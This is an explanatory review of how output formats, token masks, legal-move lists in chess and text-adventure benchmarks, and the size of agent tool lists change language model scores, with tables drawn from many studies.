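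The token limit accounts for most of the gap. Haiku ran out of tokens in 49% of its heavy JSON answers, and almost all of those were wrong. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it ran out in 2% and scored 84.0%, less than five points below its score with free reasoning.

The long form used up the tokens. With a short format like the one Lee and colleagues used, Haiku scored 90.3% on the same hard problems, even with the lower limit. Difficulty alone therefore can't explain the disagreement. The large loss required both a long form and a tight limit.

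Sonnet was less likely to hit the limit because it wrote more concisely. On problems that both models solved in free text, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku used 665.

GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, never ran out of tokens, and raising the limit left its accuracy at 36%. Its accuracy fell as the format grew, from 58% with a short format to 47% with a medium one and 36% with the full form. Fan attributes this to limited capacity, arguing that keeping track of brackets, fields and quotation marks competes with the mathematics. But the longer formats also require more content, and the detailed prose prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by nearly nine points without requiring any brackets.

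The evidence that Sonnet loses nothing is weaker than it appears in the table. When Fan later repeated the heavy JSON test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%. Fan attributes this to a change in how the company was running the model, but Sonnet's scores in free text and with the shorter formats stayed the same. Even if Fan is right about the cause, the heavy format would still have lowered scores for anyone using the model that day.

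Fan also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 problems from a harder competition. Its score fell from 96% to 91%, a difference of seven problems that could be due to chance.

Leaving the model no room to reason lowered accuracy more than any output format did. OpenAI's software can force a model to reply with a function call, which is a set of values for a program to use. When GPT-4o-mini was forced to do this, it wrote no reasoning before the call, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. When it was free to choose, it usually didn't call the function and scored 57%.

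### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

If reasoning and formatting interfere with each other, a model should do better when it finishes reasoning before it starts formatting. Lee and colleagues had the model answer in free text and then, in a second request, put its answer into the required format. This removed the loss in accuracy in most cases. Accuracy was on average 6.8 points higher than when the model did both in one pass. It improved significantly in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and got significantly worse in two.

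Several models scored higher than they had in free text. Much of the improvement was on the multiple-choice tasks, where software looks for a letter in the reply, so the second pass may have made some correct answers easier to find.

Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before writing the structured answer raised accuracy by 9.2 points on average. Some of that gain is the ordinary benefit of more thinking, but the difference between structured and free answers also nearly disappeared when the model thought first in both cases. Thinking first was less reliable than a second pass, since it made results significantly worse in 11 of the 72 combinations, and it didn't help with writing.

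Fan put both stages into one reply, with free reasoning followed by JSON. By Fan's calculation, this recovered 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o did better than it had with free reasoning alone.

Those figures probably overstate the benefit of reasoning first, because the two-stage prompt also used much shorter JSON than the heavy form, close to the medium format from the other experiment. Haiku scored 86% with the medium format without reasoning first and 82% when it reasoned first, so the shorter form could account for its whole recovery. GPT-4o-mini scored 47% with the medium format and 57% when it reasoned first, so perhaps half of its recovery came from reasoning first.

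A second request takes time and roughly doubles the number of tokens. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), who later proved the result about masking and permitted answers, proposed a faster method that uses fewer tokens in *Thinking before constraining*. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, which turns on the mask. In their later experiments, the trigger is the token that would have ended the model's text. Instead of stopping, the model adds a short JSON answer, usually fewer than 15 tokens long.

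In those later experiments, Nguyen and colleagues compared the options on grade-school maths, with masks that also restricted the answer to a whole number. Across nine models, average accuracy was 81% when the models reasoned inside the JSON, 84% with a separate formatting step and 85% with the trigger.

### Three kinds of constraint

The same paper, from October 2026, divides constraints into three kinds by what they remove. A format constraint fixes the structure of the output but lets the answer be any text. A validity constraint also removes answers that can't be right, such as a word where the question needs a number. A reasoning constraint limits how the model works towards its answer.

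The experiments used the same prompt with and without each mask. Models usually did better with format and validity constraints together than with no mask, and almost never did worse.

Part of this advantage depends on strict scoring. On grade-school maths, Gemma 2 9B scored 87% when it wrote JSON with a mask and 0% without one, because almost none of its unmasked output passed the format check. A common cause of such failures was wrapping the JSON in code-block markers, which a line of software could remove. Lee and colleagues would have counted a correct answer in that form, which helps to explain why they found that masks hurt slightly while Nguyen and colleagues found that masks help.

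The mask changes very little when a model already follows the format. When four models labeled film reviews as positive or negative, restricting their output to those two words left three scores unchanged and raised the fourth by 0.2 points.

The researchers then banned the words "positive" and "negative" and offered substitutes such as "enjoyable" and "disappointing". They left the prompt unchanged, so it still asked for the banned words, and accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. The models could evidently still judge most of the reviews, but the mask had removed the words they would have used to say so.

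The reasoning constraint was very mild and only forced the model to begin with "Let's think step by step". On grade-school maths, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 2.5. On problems from the 2026 AIME, a difficult competition, three models gained between 1 and 2.4 points and one lost 6.6. Scores varied by several points between runs, so these results give little reason to force a particular opening. Nguyen and colleagues note that writing a stricter constraint would require knowing in advance which lines of reasoning work, and that such a constraint could exclude other good ones.

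### What the author of the schema knows

Validity constraints gave the most consistent gains. The largest, 17.4 points, was on Last Letter, where the mask required exactly four letters. The models in the next table reasoned freely, then wrote a JSON answer.

| Model | No mask | Format only | Format and four letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
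| Qwen3-8B | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 50.1 | 63.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |
| Average of all ten models | 64.6 | 66.2 | 74.5 |

The JSON format added 1.6 points on average, and knowing the letter count added another 8.3. In a longer version with eight names, the format added about 1 point and knowing the letter count added about 8. Llama's 17.4-point gain came entirely from knowing the letter count.

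In one example, a model correctly listed the letters a, a, d and y, but then wrote "aaday". It had found the right letters but hadn't checked the length of its answer. With a mask that forbade a fifth letter, and its list still in context, the model wrote "aady". The person who wrote the schema knew that every question had four names and so supplied the missing check.

In another case the model wrote "H E N E", and the mask removed the spaces. That gain is closer to the one Kurt got from a more forgiving search pattern. The results don't show how many of the 8.3 points came from repairs like this and how many from correcting the letters.

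A gain from a validity constraint is still useful, since a five-letter answer is wrong when the answer must have four. But the improved score would be a poor guide to how the model would do on a list of unknown length. The gain from the letter count was also much smaller, only one point, for the strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, which rarely got the length wrong.

The same shrinking gain appeared earlier in models that learned the rules from examples. In *BenchCLAMP*, Roy, Thomson and colleagues (2022) studied semantic parsing, in which a model turns a sentence such as "When is my next meeting?" into a formal command. They trained several models on 500 examples, 5,000 examples or a full dataset, then tested each with and without a grammar. On average, the grammar added 2.7% with the smallest training sets and less than 1% with the full ones.

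For the largest model, T5-3B, the results on commands for a calendar assistant were as follows.

| Training examples | Accuracy without grammar | Accuracy with grammar | Dependence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 43.5 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| 5,000 | 73.8 | 75.9 | 2.1 |
| Full dataset | 82.6 | 83.0 | 0.4 |

The gap shrank partly because the better-trained models had fewer mistakes left to fix, but also because they had already learned most of what the grammar enforces. The grammar removed about 9% of the model's errors with 500 training examples and about 2% with the full dataset.

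These models trained without a mask, on commands that people had checked. Each training step raised the probability of the correct token and lowered that of every other token, including the invalid ones. A game-playing agent that trains with a mask gets no such signal against invalid actions, so more practice doesn't necessarily reduce its dependence gap.

The grammar also contained information missing from the smaller sets of examples. Roy and colleagues built it from the full training set, even when the model had only 500 examples. When they built it from those 500 examples instead, the gain for another model, T5-large, fell from 3.7 to 3.0 points on the calendar commands and from 4.6 to 2.7 on a second dataset. Most of the gain therefore came from enforcing rules already present in the model's own examples, and the rest came from the extra data.

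Some rules were harder to learn. When models diagrammed the grammar of a sentence, their output had to include every word in order. Even fine-tuned models often broke this rule without a mask.

The grammar could also lower accuracy when the model had enough training data. On a third dataset, of commands for a virtual assistant, the grammar covered only 96.6% of the correct answers in the test set, because some combined elements in ways that never occurred in the training data. The grammar still raised T5-3B's accuracy from 60.9% to 64.1% with 500 training examples, but lowered it from 86.3% to 85.6% with the full dataset, probably because the model could now produce some correct commands that the grammar did not allow.

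## What game scores show when a language model is given the legal moves

A schema that requires four letters gives the model one fact about the answer. A list of legal chess moves gives it far more, because compiling the list requires knowing where every piece stands and how it moves. A simple grammar can require a move to be written as two squares, such as "h5e8", but it can't replace the list, because whether a move is legal depends on the position. Anyone who tests language models on games therefore has to decide what happens when a model plays an illegal move.

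### One position, four scores

After 1 e4 e5 2 Bc4 Nc6 3 Qh5 Nf6, White can give checkmate at once by capturing the pawn on f7 with the queen. This is the only one of White's 43 legal moves that gives mate.

Suppose a model finds the mate 50% of the time and plays another legal move 10% of the time. The other 40% of the time, it tries to move its queen from h5 to e8, which is illegal because the pawn on f7 blocks the path.

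| What the test does about illegal moves | Model gives mate | Model loses at once |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the game as a loss | 50% | 40% |
| Plays a random legal move instead | 51% | 0 |
| Allows one retry, then ends the game as a loss | 70% | 16% |
| Lists the legal moves in the prompt, then ends the game as a loss | 80% | 2% |

The first three rows follow from the same probabilities, assuming that each retry is an independent attempt. The numbers in the last row are invented, because adding a list of legal moves changes the prompt and nobody can calculate in advance how the model will respond.

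Unlike a mask, a list of legal moves in the prompt doesn't prevent a model from playing an illegal one. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) gave models the complete list at every turn of tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and chess. They still played illegal moves, more often in the harder games, Connect Four and chess.

The notation of the list also matters. Standard algebraic notation marks checkmate with "#", so a list that includes "Qxf7#" shows the model which move is mate. In the notation that chess programs use, the same move is "h5f7", with no mark for checkmate.

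### The same models with and without a list

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) asked models for a move in each of 1,000 positions, with and without a list of legal moves. The models could see the board and reason before answering. The next table gives the percentage of answers that were legal and the percentage that were among the three best moves according to the chess engine Stockfish.

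| Model | Legal, no list | Legal, with list | Top three, no list | Top three, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0 | 99.6 | 62.0 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 99.4 | 40.5 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6 | 97.5 | 29.3 | 25.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4 | 99.6 | 18.2 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8 | 96.2 | 2.1 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess | 87.6 | 92.9 | 20.2 | 40.2 |
| Random legal move | – | 100 | – | 14.8 |

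When given a list of the legal moves, Qwen3-8B went from almost never playing a legal move to almost always playing one. But it chose good moves no more often than a random player.

Without a list of legal moves, GPT-4.1 played an illegal move in more than a quarter of positions, yet it found slightly more of the best moves than it did with the list. The same is true of o3 and Gemini. These differences in best moves found are only about three points each and could be due to chance, and some other models, such as Claude, found many more good moves with the list. Still, a list can apparently stop a model from playing illegal moves without improving its choice of good ones.

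Qwen3-8B-Chess is a version of Qwen3-8B that Liu and colleagues trained on chess. Without the list of legal moves, 88% of its moves were still legal, so it had learned a good deal about the rules. But it found only half as many good moves as it did with the list, and the small increase in illegal moves can't explain that drop. Part of its training data came from games on the same platform, where most players had the list, so it may have learned to choose moves from a list.

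Smaller models may not learn without a list of the legal moves. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on chess by reinforcement learning and found no meaningful progress unless the prompt included the legal moves.

Liu and colleagues also had models play whole games against each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned a rating of 1819 with the list of legal moves and 1616 without it. By the usual rating formula, that 203-point difference corresponds to an expected score of about 76% for the model with the list against the same model without it. GPT-4.1 rated 63 points higher with the list, which corresponds to about 59%. For both models, the 95% intervals for the two ratings overlap.

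DeepSeek-V3 was rated 1553 with the list of legal moves and 1482 without it, while the random player was rated 1524. The intervals for these ratings overlap too, and the comparison is unequal because the random player always picks from the legal moves. A model without the list can lose to the random player by making illegal moves, even if its legal moves are better.

### When asking for the list is part of the test

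In *LLM CHESS* (2025), by Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, a model has to request the legal moves through a tool. It can request the board with a second tool, and it makes its move with a third. A model that repeatedly fails to give a valid action loses the game.

The table shows two models' scores over 30 games against an opponent that moves at random. Both models ran at low reasoning effort, and a draw counts as half a win.

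| Set-up | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with legal moves on request | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Standard, with the board in FEN | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| No legal moves available | 36.7 | 86.7 |

FEN is a compact way to write a chess position on one line. The main text compares the last row with the first and concludes that o4-mini did better without the legal moves. An appendix uses the games with FEN as the baseline, and against that baseline both models scored lower without the legal moves, Grok by 27 points and o4-mini by 8. With 30 games per score, o4-mini's difference is too small to show whether it plays better or worse without the legal moves.

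Putting the legal moves in the prompt raised o4-mini's score by 20 points over the standard set-up, where the model could get the same moves through tools. A low score in the standard set-up can therefore reflect trouble with the tools as well as with chess.

### Skill at chess and knowledge of the board

The best argument for supplying legal moves is that illegal moves can otherwise hide a model's other weaknesses. In *LLM CHESS*, Qwen2.5-Max played 30 games against an opponent that moved at random and made no fatal errors with the tools. It drew 29 games and lost the other, and the average game lasted almost until the limit of 200 half-moves. These results clearly show that it lacked the skill to win even with the legal moves available, which would have been impossible to tell if it had forfeited the games over illegal moves.

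The opposing view is that knowing which moves are legal is part of playing chess, and that a list of legal moves hides a model's failure to follow the game. Liu and colleagues' blindfold test supports this view. It gives the model the moves played so far but no board, so the model has to work out where the pieces are. The table shows the percentage of moves that were legal.

| Model | Board, with list | Board, no list | Blindfold, with list | Blindfold, no list |
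|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.6 | 98.0 | 98.4 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4 | 85.5 | 98.7 | 68.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 99.8 | 90.7 | 97.8 | 43.6 |

ByteDance's model Doubao lost two points when it had the list of legal moves but 47 when it didn't. Anyone who looked only at the games with the list would conclude that it could follow a game without seeing the board.

Even when a model has the list of legal moves, the quality of its moves reveals some of the problem. Doubao's share of top-three moves fell from 39% to 32% when it was not shown the board. But the list also contains clues about the position, so a model can recover part of the board without remembering the game. If "a1b1" is on the list, for example, the player must have a piece on a1 that can move sideways.

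A model can know the rules and still fail to track the board. In another of Liu and colleagues' tests, models had to list all the legal moves of one piece. DeepSeek-R1 found about 98% of them, and nearly every move it listed was correct. But when it had to choose a move without a list of legal ones, only 82.5% of its choices were legal when it was given the board, and 44.6% when it wasn't. It evidently knew how the pieces move but didn't always apply that knowledge to the current position.

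### Kaggle's Game Arena

Kaggle, Google's data science platform, opened a public competition for language models in August 2025. In *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Google describes its Game Arena as a standardised test in which every model plays through the same open-source harness.

The chess harness gives the model the position and the moves played so far but deliberately leaves out the list of legal moves, according to tontuftechies' *Meet Kaggle's Game Arena* (2025), a personal blog post. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* quotes the organisers, who describe the games as having "no tools, no move validation". The harness does check each move after the model submits it, and a model that fails to produce a legal move in four attempts loses the game.

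Eight models played in an opening knockout tournament. Pedro Pinhata (2025), in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*, reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 forfeited all four of its games against o3, none of which lasted more than eight moves. At times it correctly identified where each piece was but not how the pieces moved. In other games it had the pieces on the wrong squares, and the score doesn't distinguish between these two failures.

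Only one of the four quarter-final matches, between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, had more checkmates than forfeits. But most games in the whole tournament ended in checkmate, according to The Spectator's *llm chess*. OpenAI's o3 won the tournament, winning every round 4–0, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*.

Forfeits for illegal moves had a large effect on some models' results. Lou and colleagues report that they caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in the Game Arena chess competition. A legal-move list might not have prevented all of those losses, because a model that has lost track of the board can easily go on to lose by checkmate.

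In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had taken first and second place on the leaderboard by February 2026, and describes a significant improvement over the Gemini 2.5 models.

### Illegal moves in late 2026

The strongest models now rarely play illegal moves. chessbenchllm's online leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, includes models released as late as November 2026. Under its published rules, a model is given the board and the moves played so far. It gets one retry after an illegal move, and a second illegal move loses the game. The rules don't mention a list of legal moves.

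| Model (reasoning effort) | Released | Legal on first attempt (%) | Rating | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | November 2026 | 99.8 | 2243 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 99.5 | 1996 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | November 2026 | 98.2 | 1867 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | April 2026 | 97.2 | 378 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (default) | June 2025 | 92.8 | 345 | 48 |
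| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 53.8 | −500 | 369 |
| Random player | – | 100 | 400 | 2,003 |

The rule for handling illegal moves matters a great deal even for models that are right 98% of the time, because errors add up over a game. If each model makes 40 moves per game and its errors are independent, GPT-6 Astra would attempt at least one illegal move in about 18% of games and Claude Fable 5.2 in about 52%. Under a rule of immediate forfeit, Claude would lose about half its games because of illegal moves. With one retry, the figure would be about 1%.

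The errors may not be independent, though, since a model that has misread the board could easily misread it again. GPT-5.5 at high effort has a slightly lower rating than the random player, although 97% of its first attempts are legal. If its errors were independent, it would forfeit only about 3% of its games. Either its retries often fail too, or its legal moves are very bad.

Legal play also doesn't guarantee that a model is reasoning about the board. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, released in 2023, makes a legal move on the first attempt 99.6% of the time and has a rating of 1643, far above many newer models. For the strongest models of 2026, a legal-move list can no longer raise scores much by preventing illegal moves, but it could still change which legal moves they choose, as it did for o3.

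### Text adventures and the valid-action handicap

Researchers had the same argument about text adventures before language models could play chess. *Interactive Fiction Games* (2019) introduced Jericho, a framework for testing agents on games such as Zork. *Language Decision Transformers with Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments* (2023) gives a vocabulary of about 2,000 words and up to four words per command, which makes $2000^4$, or 16 trillion, possible commands, nearly all of them nonsense.

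Jericho can give the agent a list of commands that work, which its creators call a handicap. To make the list, the software saves the game and fills in templates, such as "put _ in _", with the objects it has identified. It tries each command and keeps those that change the game world. Trying so many commands at every step makes the game much slower to run.

A list made this way helps an agent more than a list of legal chess moves does. A chess player can work out every legal move from the board and the rules, but in a text adventure, the only way to find out whether a statue moves may be to push it. If "push statue" is on the list, the agent learns something about the puzzle that a human player would have to discover. But a command that only provides information, such as reading a sign, may change nothing in the game world and so be missing from the list.

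Once researchers had given the first agents the valid-action list, they had a reason to give it to later ones. *Eye of the Beholder* (2021) used the list to make its comparison with earlier agents fair. That is reasonable for comparing two agents, but the resulting scores don't show how well an agent would play if it had to generate its own commands.

In 2020, Yao and colleagues introduced CALM, which *A Survey of Text Games for Reinforcement Learning informed by Natural Language* (2021) lists among the projects built on Jericho. They trained a language model on records of people playing text adventures. In each situation, the model proposed a short list of commands, and a reinforcement learning agent learned which to choose. On about half the games, CALM matched or beat agents that were given the list of valid commands.

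CALM's list still constrained the agent's choices, but it came from a model of what people tend to type rather than from the game's code. Its success, like that of the short command list from the Zork guide, suggests that knowing which commands are sensible can be as useful as knowing which ones work.

### A filter the model wrote itself

Lou and colleagues went further in *AutoHarness* by having the language model write the program that rejects its illegal moves. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to write two functions, one to propose a move and one to check whether a move is legal. The software ran this code in ten copies of the game, for up to 1,000 steps each, and stopped a run at the first illegal move. It then returned up to five failures, with their error messages, and Gemini revised the code. A search algorithm kept several versions and chose which to improve next, mainly by how many legal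 moves each had made.

The researchers removed any list of available moves from the games' text so the code could not copy it. Writing a filter took 14.5 rounds on average, but the one for chess took 64.

The finished filters were 100% accurate on new test runs in all 145 games, which included chess, checkers and Sudoku. Each filter was tested on ten runs of 1,000 steps. If the steps were independent, this would put the error rate below about 0.03%, but a filter could still get a rarely used chess rule wrong, such as en passant.

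Lou and colleagues then compared Flash with its filter to the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 16 two-player games, with 40 matches per game, Flash with its filter won 56.3% of matches against Pro and lost 38.2%. It won 64.8% of matches against Flash without the filter. The average rewards in 16 one-player games were as follows.

| Player | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.673 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.707 |
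| Gemini 2.5 Flash with its filter | 0.745 |
| GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort | 0.844 |
| Program written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no language model during play | 0.870 |

Pro played without a filter, so the result does not compare the two models' strategic skill. Illegal moves may have caused some of Pro's losses too, and a filter might have helped it as much as it helped Flash. The result does show that the smaller model with a filter can do better than the larger model alone.

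Whether the filter counts as Flash's ability depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Flash wrote the filter's code, and no person told it the rules that the code contains. If the score is supposed to measure whether the model can learn a new game's rules through practice and use them, the filter is part of what is being tested, and it would be odd to remove it before scoring.

But Flash wrote the filter with feedback from the game, which marked every move as legal or illegal, much as the true mask supplied the correct answers for Zabounidis and colleagues' feasibility classifier. In a new setting without that feedback, Flash would have no filter and would go back to making illegal moves. The filter also depended partly on the search algorithm, which Lou and colleagues designed. The score with the filter is no evidence that Flash can follow the board while it chooses a move, because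 the filter catches the illegal moves that would show it can't.

In the last row of the table, Flash wrote code that chose every move, so no language model took part in the games. The program did slightly better than GPT-5.2 and cost almost nothing to run. This is good evidence that Flash can write game-playing programs after up to 256 rounds of practice, but it doesn't show that Flash plays better than GPT-5.2, which had no practice and had to work out each move during the game.

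The case for counting a component as part of a model's ability is much weaker when the component comes from another system. Queen, a chess-playing language model from Princeton, has a rating of 2697, close to a strong grandmaster's. It contains a network taken from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which rates 2987 by itself. Novaknown reported in *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026) that without this network, the remaining language model rates 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Even the 514 rating needs some care, because the language model had learned to put the network's output into words and, like an agent trained with an action mask, never had to learn to play without it.

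## What changes when an agent is given fewer tools

The list of tools given to a language model that books travel or edits software is the closest thing it has to a list of legal moves. A tool is a function that other software runs for the model, such as searching a calendar or deleting a file. In *ComplexMCP* (2026), a test of agents with many tools, the prompt gives each tool's name and description and instructs the model to call a tool by writing a JSON object with the tool's name and the values to use. The software runs the call and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step.

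A tool list, like a list of legal moves in a chess prompt, doesn't restrict what the model can write. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) reports 464 calls to nonexistent functions across 4,388 logged conversations with six models.

Giving an agent fewer tools shortens the prompt, leaves the model with fewer similar tools to confuse, and reduces what the agent can do. The reduced ability lowers the maximum return if the task needs a missing tool. The other two effects should help, sometimes a good deal. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) describes five services whose 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens before the user asks for anything. Anthropic also attributes many errors to similar names, such as "notification-send-user" and "notification-send-channel".

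### Long lists and similar tools

An agent's accuracy falls as its list of tools grows, even when the right tool is always on the list. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), a model shown every tool picked the right one 92.4% of the time from 15 tools and 78.2% from 640. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) added made-up tools to a working set of 15, and the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 68% with the original set to 51% with 120 tools. When the researchers used an earlier round of 400 requests to choose 43 of the 120 tools, accuracy rose to 60%.

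Confusion between tools seems to explain more of this loss than prompt length does. In *JTPRO* (2026), going from 500 to 1,000 tools mainly made models worse at choosing a tool. When they chose the right one, they still filled in its values well. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) found that clearer descriptions made agents more robust to extra tools, which wouldn't happen if length were the only problem.

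A test in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* (2026) comes close to isolating the effect of prompt length. With tool search, GPT-5.4 gets a brief list of the available tools and looks up a full definition when it needs one, so the prompt is shorter but the model has the same options. On 250 tasks with 36 servers (programs that each offer a group of tools), tool search used 47% fewer tokens than providing all the full definitions up front, with the same accuracy. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the result suggests that for a strong model, a shorter prompt mostly saves money.

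### Showing only the relevant tools

Retrieval goes further and hides most tools until a search finds them. An early method, Gan and Sun's RAG-MCP (2025), works with servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. According to *MCP-Zero* (2025), RAG-MCP compares the user's request with each server's documentation and gives the model all the tools from the closest match. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) reports that the RAG-MCP tests ranged from 1 to 11,100 tools and that results clearly worsened as the number grew.

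Anthropic's tool search initially shows the model a search tool and perhaps a few common tools. A typical search adds three to five more. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, this raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. Opus 4.5 gained far fewer points, but it also started with fewer errors. Tool search eliminated 42% of them, compared with 49% of Opus 4's, so the benefit shrank less than the difference in points implies.

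The search may miss the right tool. In *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026), the search picked three tools out of 121, and these included a right one 97.1% of the time. If a task needed ten such searches and the misses were independent, at least one search would miss the right tool in about a quarter of tasks.

A longer list reduces this risk but brings back the confusion. Repantis and colleagues trained a small program to decide how many tools to show for each request. With 370 tools available, it showed about seven on average and included the right one 90.3% of the time. Always showing 50 raised that only to 90.8%. In a harder test, a fixed list of five did better overall than the program, 64.7% to 61.9%. But when the search ranked the right tool 6th to 20th, the program still included it 17% of the time, which a fixed list of five could never do.

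The shorter lists also helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose the right tool. When that tool was on the list but not ranked first, Claude picked it 77% of the time from the program's lists and 61% of the time from lists of five. If each percentage counts only lists that included the right tool, the two percentages cover somewhat different requests, because the program sometimes left out the right tool when it ranked second to fifth.

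### When a planner chooses the tool

*ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) compared several ways of shortening a list of 100 tools. Four models attempted 102 artificial tasks involving calendars, email and files. To move a dentist appointment, for example, an agent has to search for the event and then update it. The table shows the averages for the four models.

| Tools shown at each step | Average number | Tasks completed (%) | Tokens per task |
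|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100 | 83 | 24,569 |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 61 | 4,407 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72 | 5,039 |
| Every tool whose inputs are available | 5.7 | 65 | 4,354 |
| Next tool in a planner's sequence | 1 | 99 | 2,405 |

Keyword matching did worse than showing every tool, probably in part because it dropped tools that the tasks needed. The fourth method is the closest to an action mask in a game, because it removes tools that can't yet work. Its low score is odd, since it should never remove the correct next tool. The simulator may be partly responsible. It returned a prepared result for a tool, apparently without checking the inputs, so an agent with the full list might have skipped a step and still finished.

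In the last row, the model has no choice of tool. The planner uses what each tool needs and produces to find the shortest sequence that reaches the goal, then shows the model only the next tool in it. The model only fills in the values, so good tool choices should be credited to the planner.

The dependence gap varied widely between models. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 94% of tasks with the planner and 48% with the full list, a gap of 46 points. Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task either way, so the planner only cut its token use from 24,858 to 1,819 per task and slightly reduced its wrong choices.

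### Copilot's shorter list

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had about 40 built-in tools in the editor VS Code. In *How we're making GitHub Copilot smarter with fewer tools* (2025), GitHub reports cutting the initial list to 13, including tools for reading and editing files, searching code and using the terminal. It says the full set lowered success by 2 to 5 percentage points on coding benchmarks with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the full set, the agent sometimes ignored instructions or called tools it didn't need.

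GitHub put Copilot's other tools into four groups, such as testing and web interaction, which the model can open when it needs them. The 13 visible tools also include the terminal, which can do much of what the hidden tools do. The change therefore simplified the agent's choices without taking away much ability.

Opening a group takes an extra step, so GitHub also predicts which tools a request will need and shows them at the start. In its benchmarks, the right tool was already visible 94.5% of the time with this method and 69.0% with a fixed list. If the prediction misses a tool, the agent can still use it after opening its group.

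### Hiding a tool without deleting it

*Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025), from the makers of the general-purpose agent Manus, advises against changing the tool list in the middle of a task. One of its two reasons is that the model would usually have to process almost the whole prompt again. A model can store its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them at the next step, but any change to the text invalidates everything stored after that point, and tool definitions usually come near the start.

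Ji says that Claude Sonnet costs $0.30 per million stored tokens and $3 per million new ones, and that a typical Manus task takes about 50 tool calls. Reading the 55,000 tokens of tool definitions in Anthropic's example 50 times would cost about $0.83 if the model could reuse them each time and $8.25 if it never could.

Removing a tool can also confuse the model. If earlier steps used that tool, the model may try to call it again or write an invalid call. Manus therefore leaves every tool definition in the prompt and masks tokens to control which tools the model can choose. This is easy because all browser tools have names that start with "browser_" and all command-line tools have names that start with "shell_". The software can write the start of a tool call, up to "browser_", and let the model complete the name.

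A mask doesn't shorten the prompt, so the model still reads about tools it can't use. Ji reports no measurements of how this affects accuracy. Tool search now avoids some of the drawbacks of both methods. Visual Studio Code's *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (2026) explains that Copilot adds new tool definitions at the end of the prompt, so the stored calculations remain valid.

| Method | Prompt | Stored calculations | Can the agent use the tool? |
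|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the definition mid-task | Shorter | Mostly lost | No, though the model may still try |
| Mask the tool's name | Same length | Kept | No |
| Load the definition when needed | Shorter | Kept | Yes, if the search finds it |

### Special commands or a plain shell

A shorter tool list doesn't always mean a smaller action space. SWE-agent, a coding agent released in 2024, came with commands designed for language models. Its developers later made mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a shell, the standard text interface for running commands on a computer. The model can use this single tool to search, edit, run or delete almost anything. Replacing the special commands with a shell therefore shortens the tool list but also removes most of the restrictions on what the agent can do.

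The minimal agent is about 100 lines of code. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, it solved 74% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, according to SWE-agent's project page. SWE-bench now uses the same agent to compare language models, so that differences in tools don't affect the results.

This shows that a strong model can do well without special commands, but showing that the commands are useless would require testing the same model with both interfaces.

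*Better tools made Copilot code review worse* (GitHub, 2026) describes a more direct comparison. Copilot's code reviewer had used commands, partly inspired by SWE-agent, that returned extra lines of code around each result. GitHub explains that the extra lines were there because earlier models made fewer tool calls and were worse at finding context for themselves. When GitHub replaced these commands with three simpler ones modelled on standard shell tools, reviews cost more and caught fewer problems.

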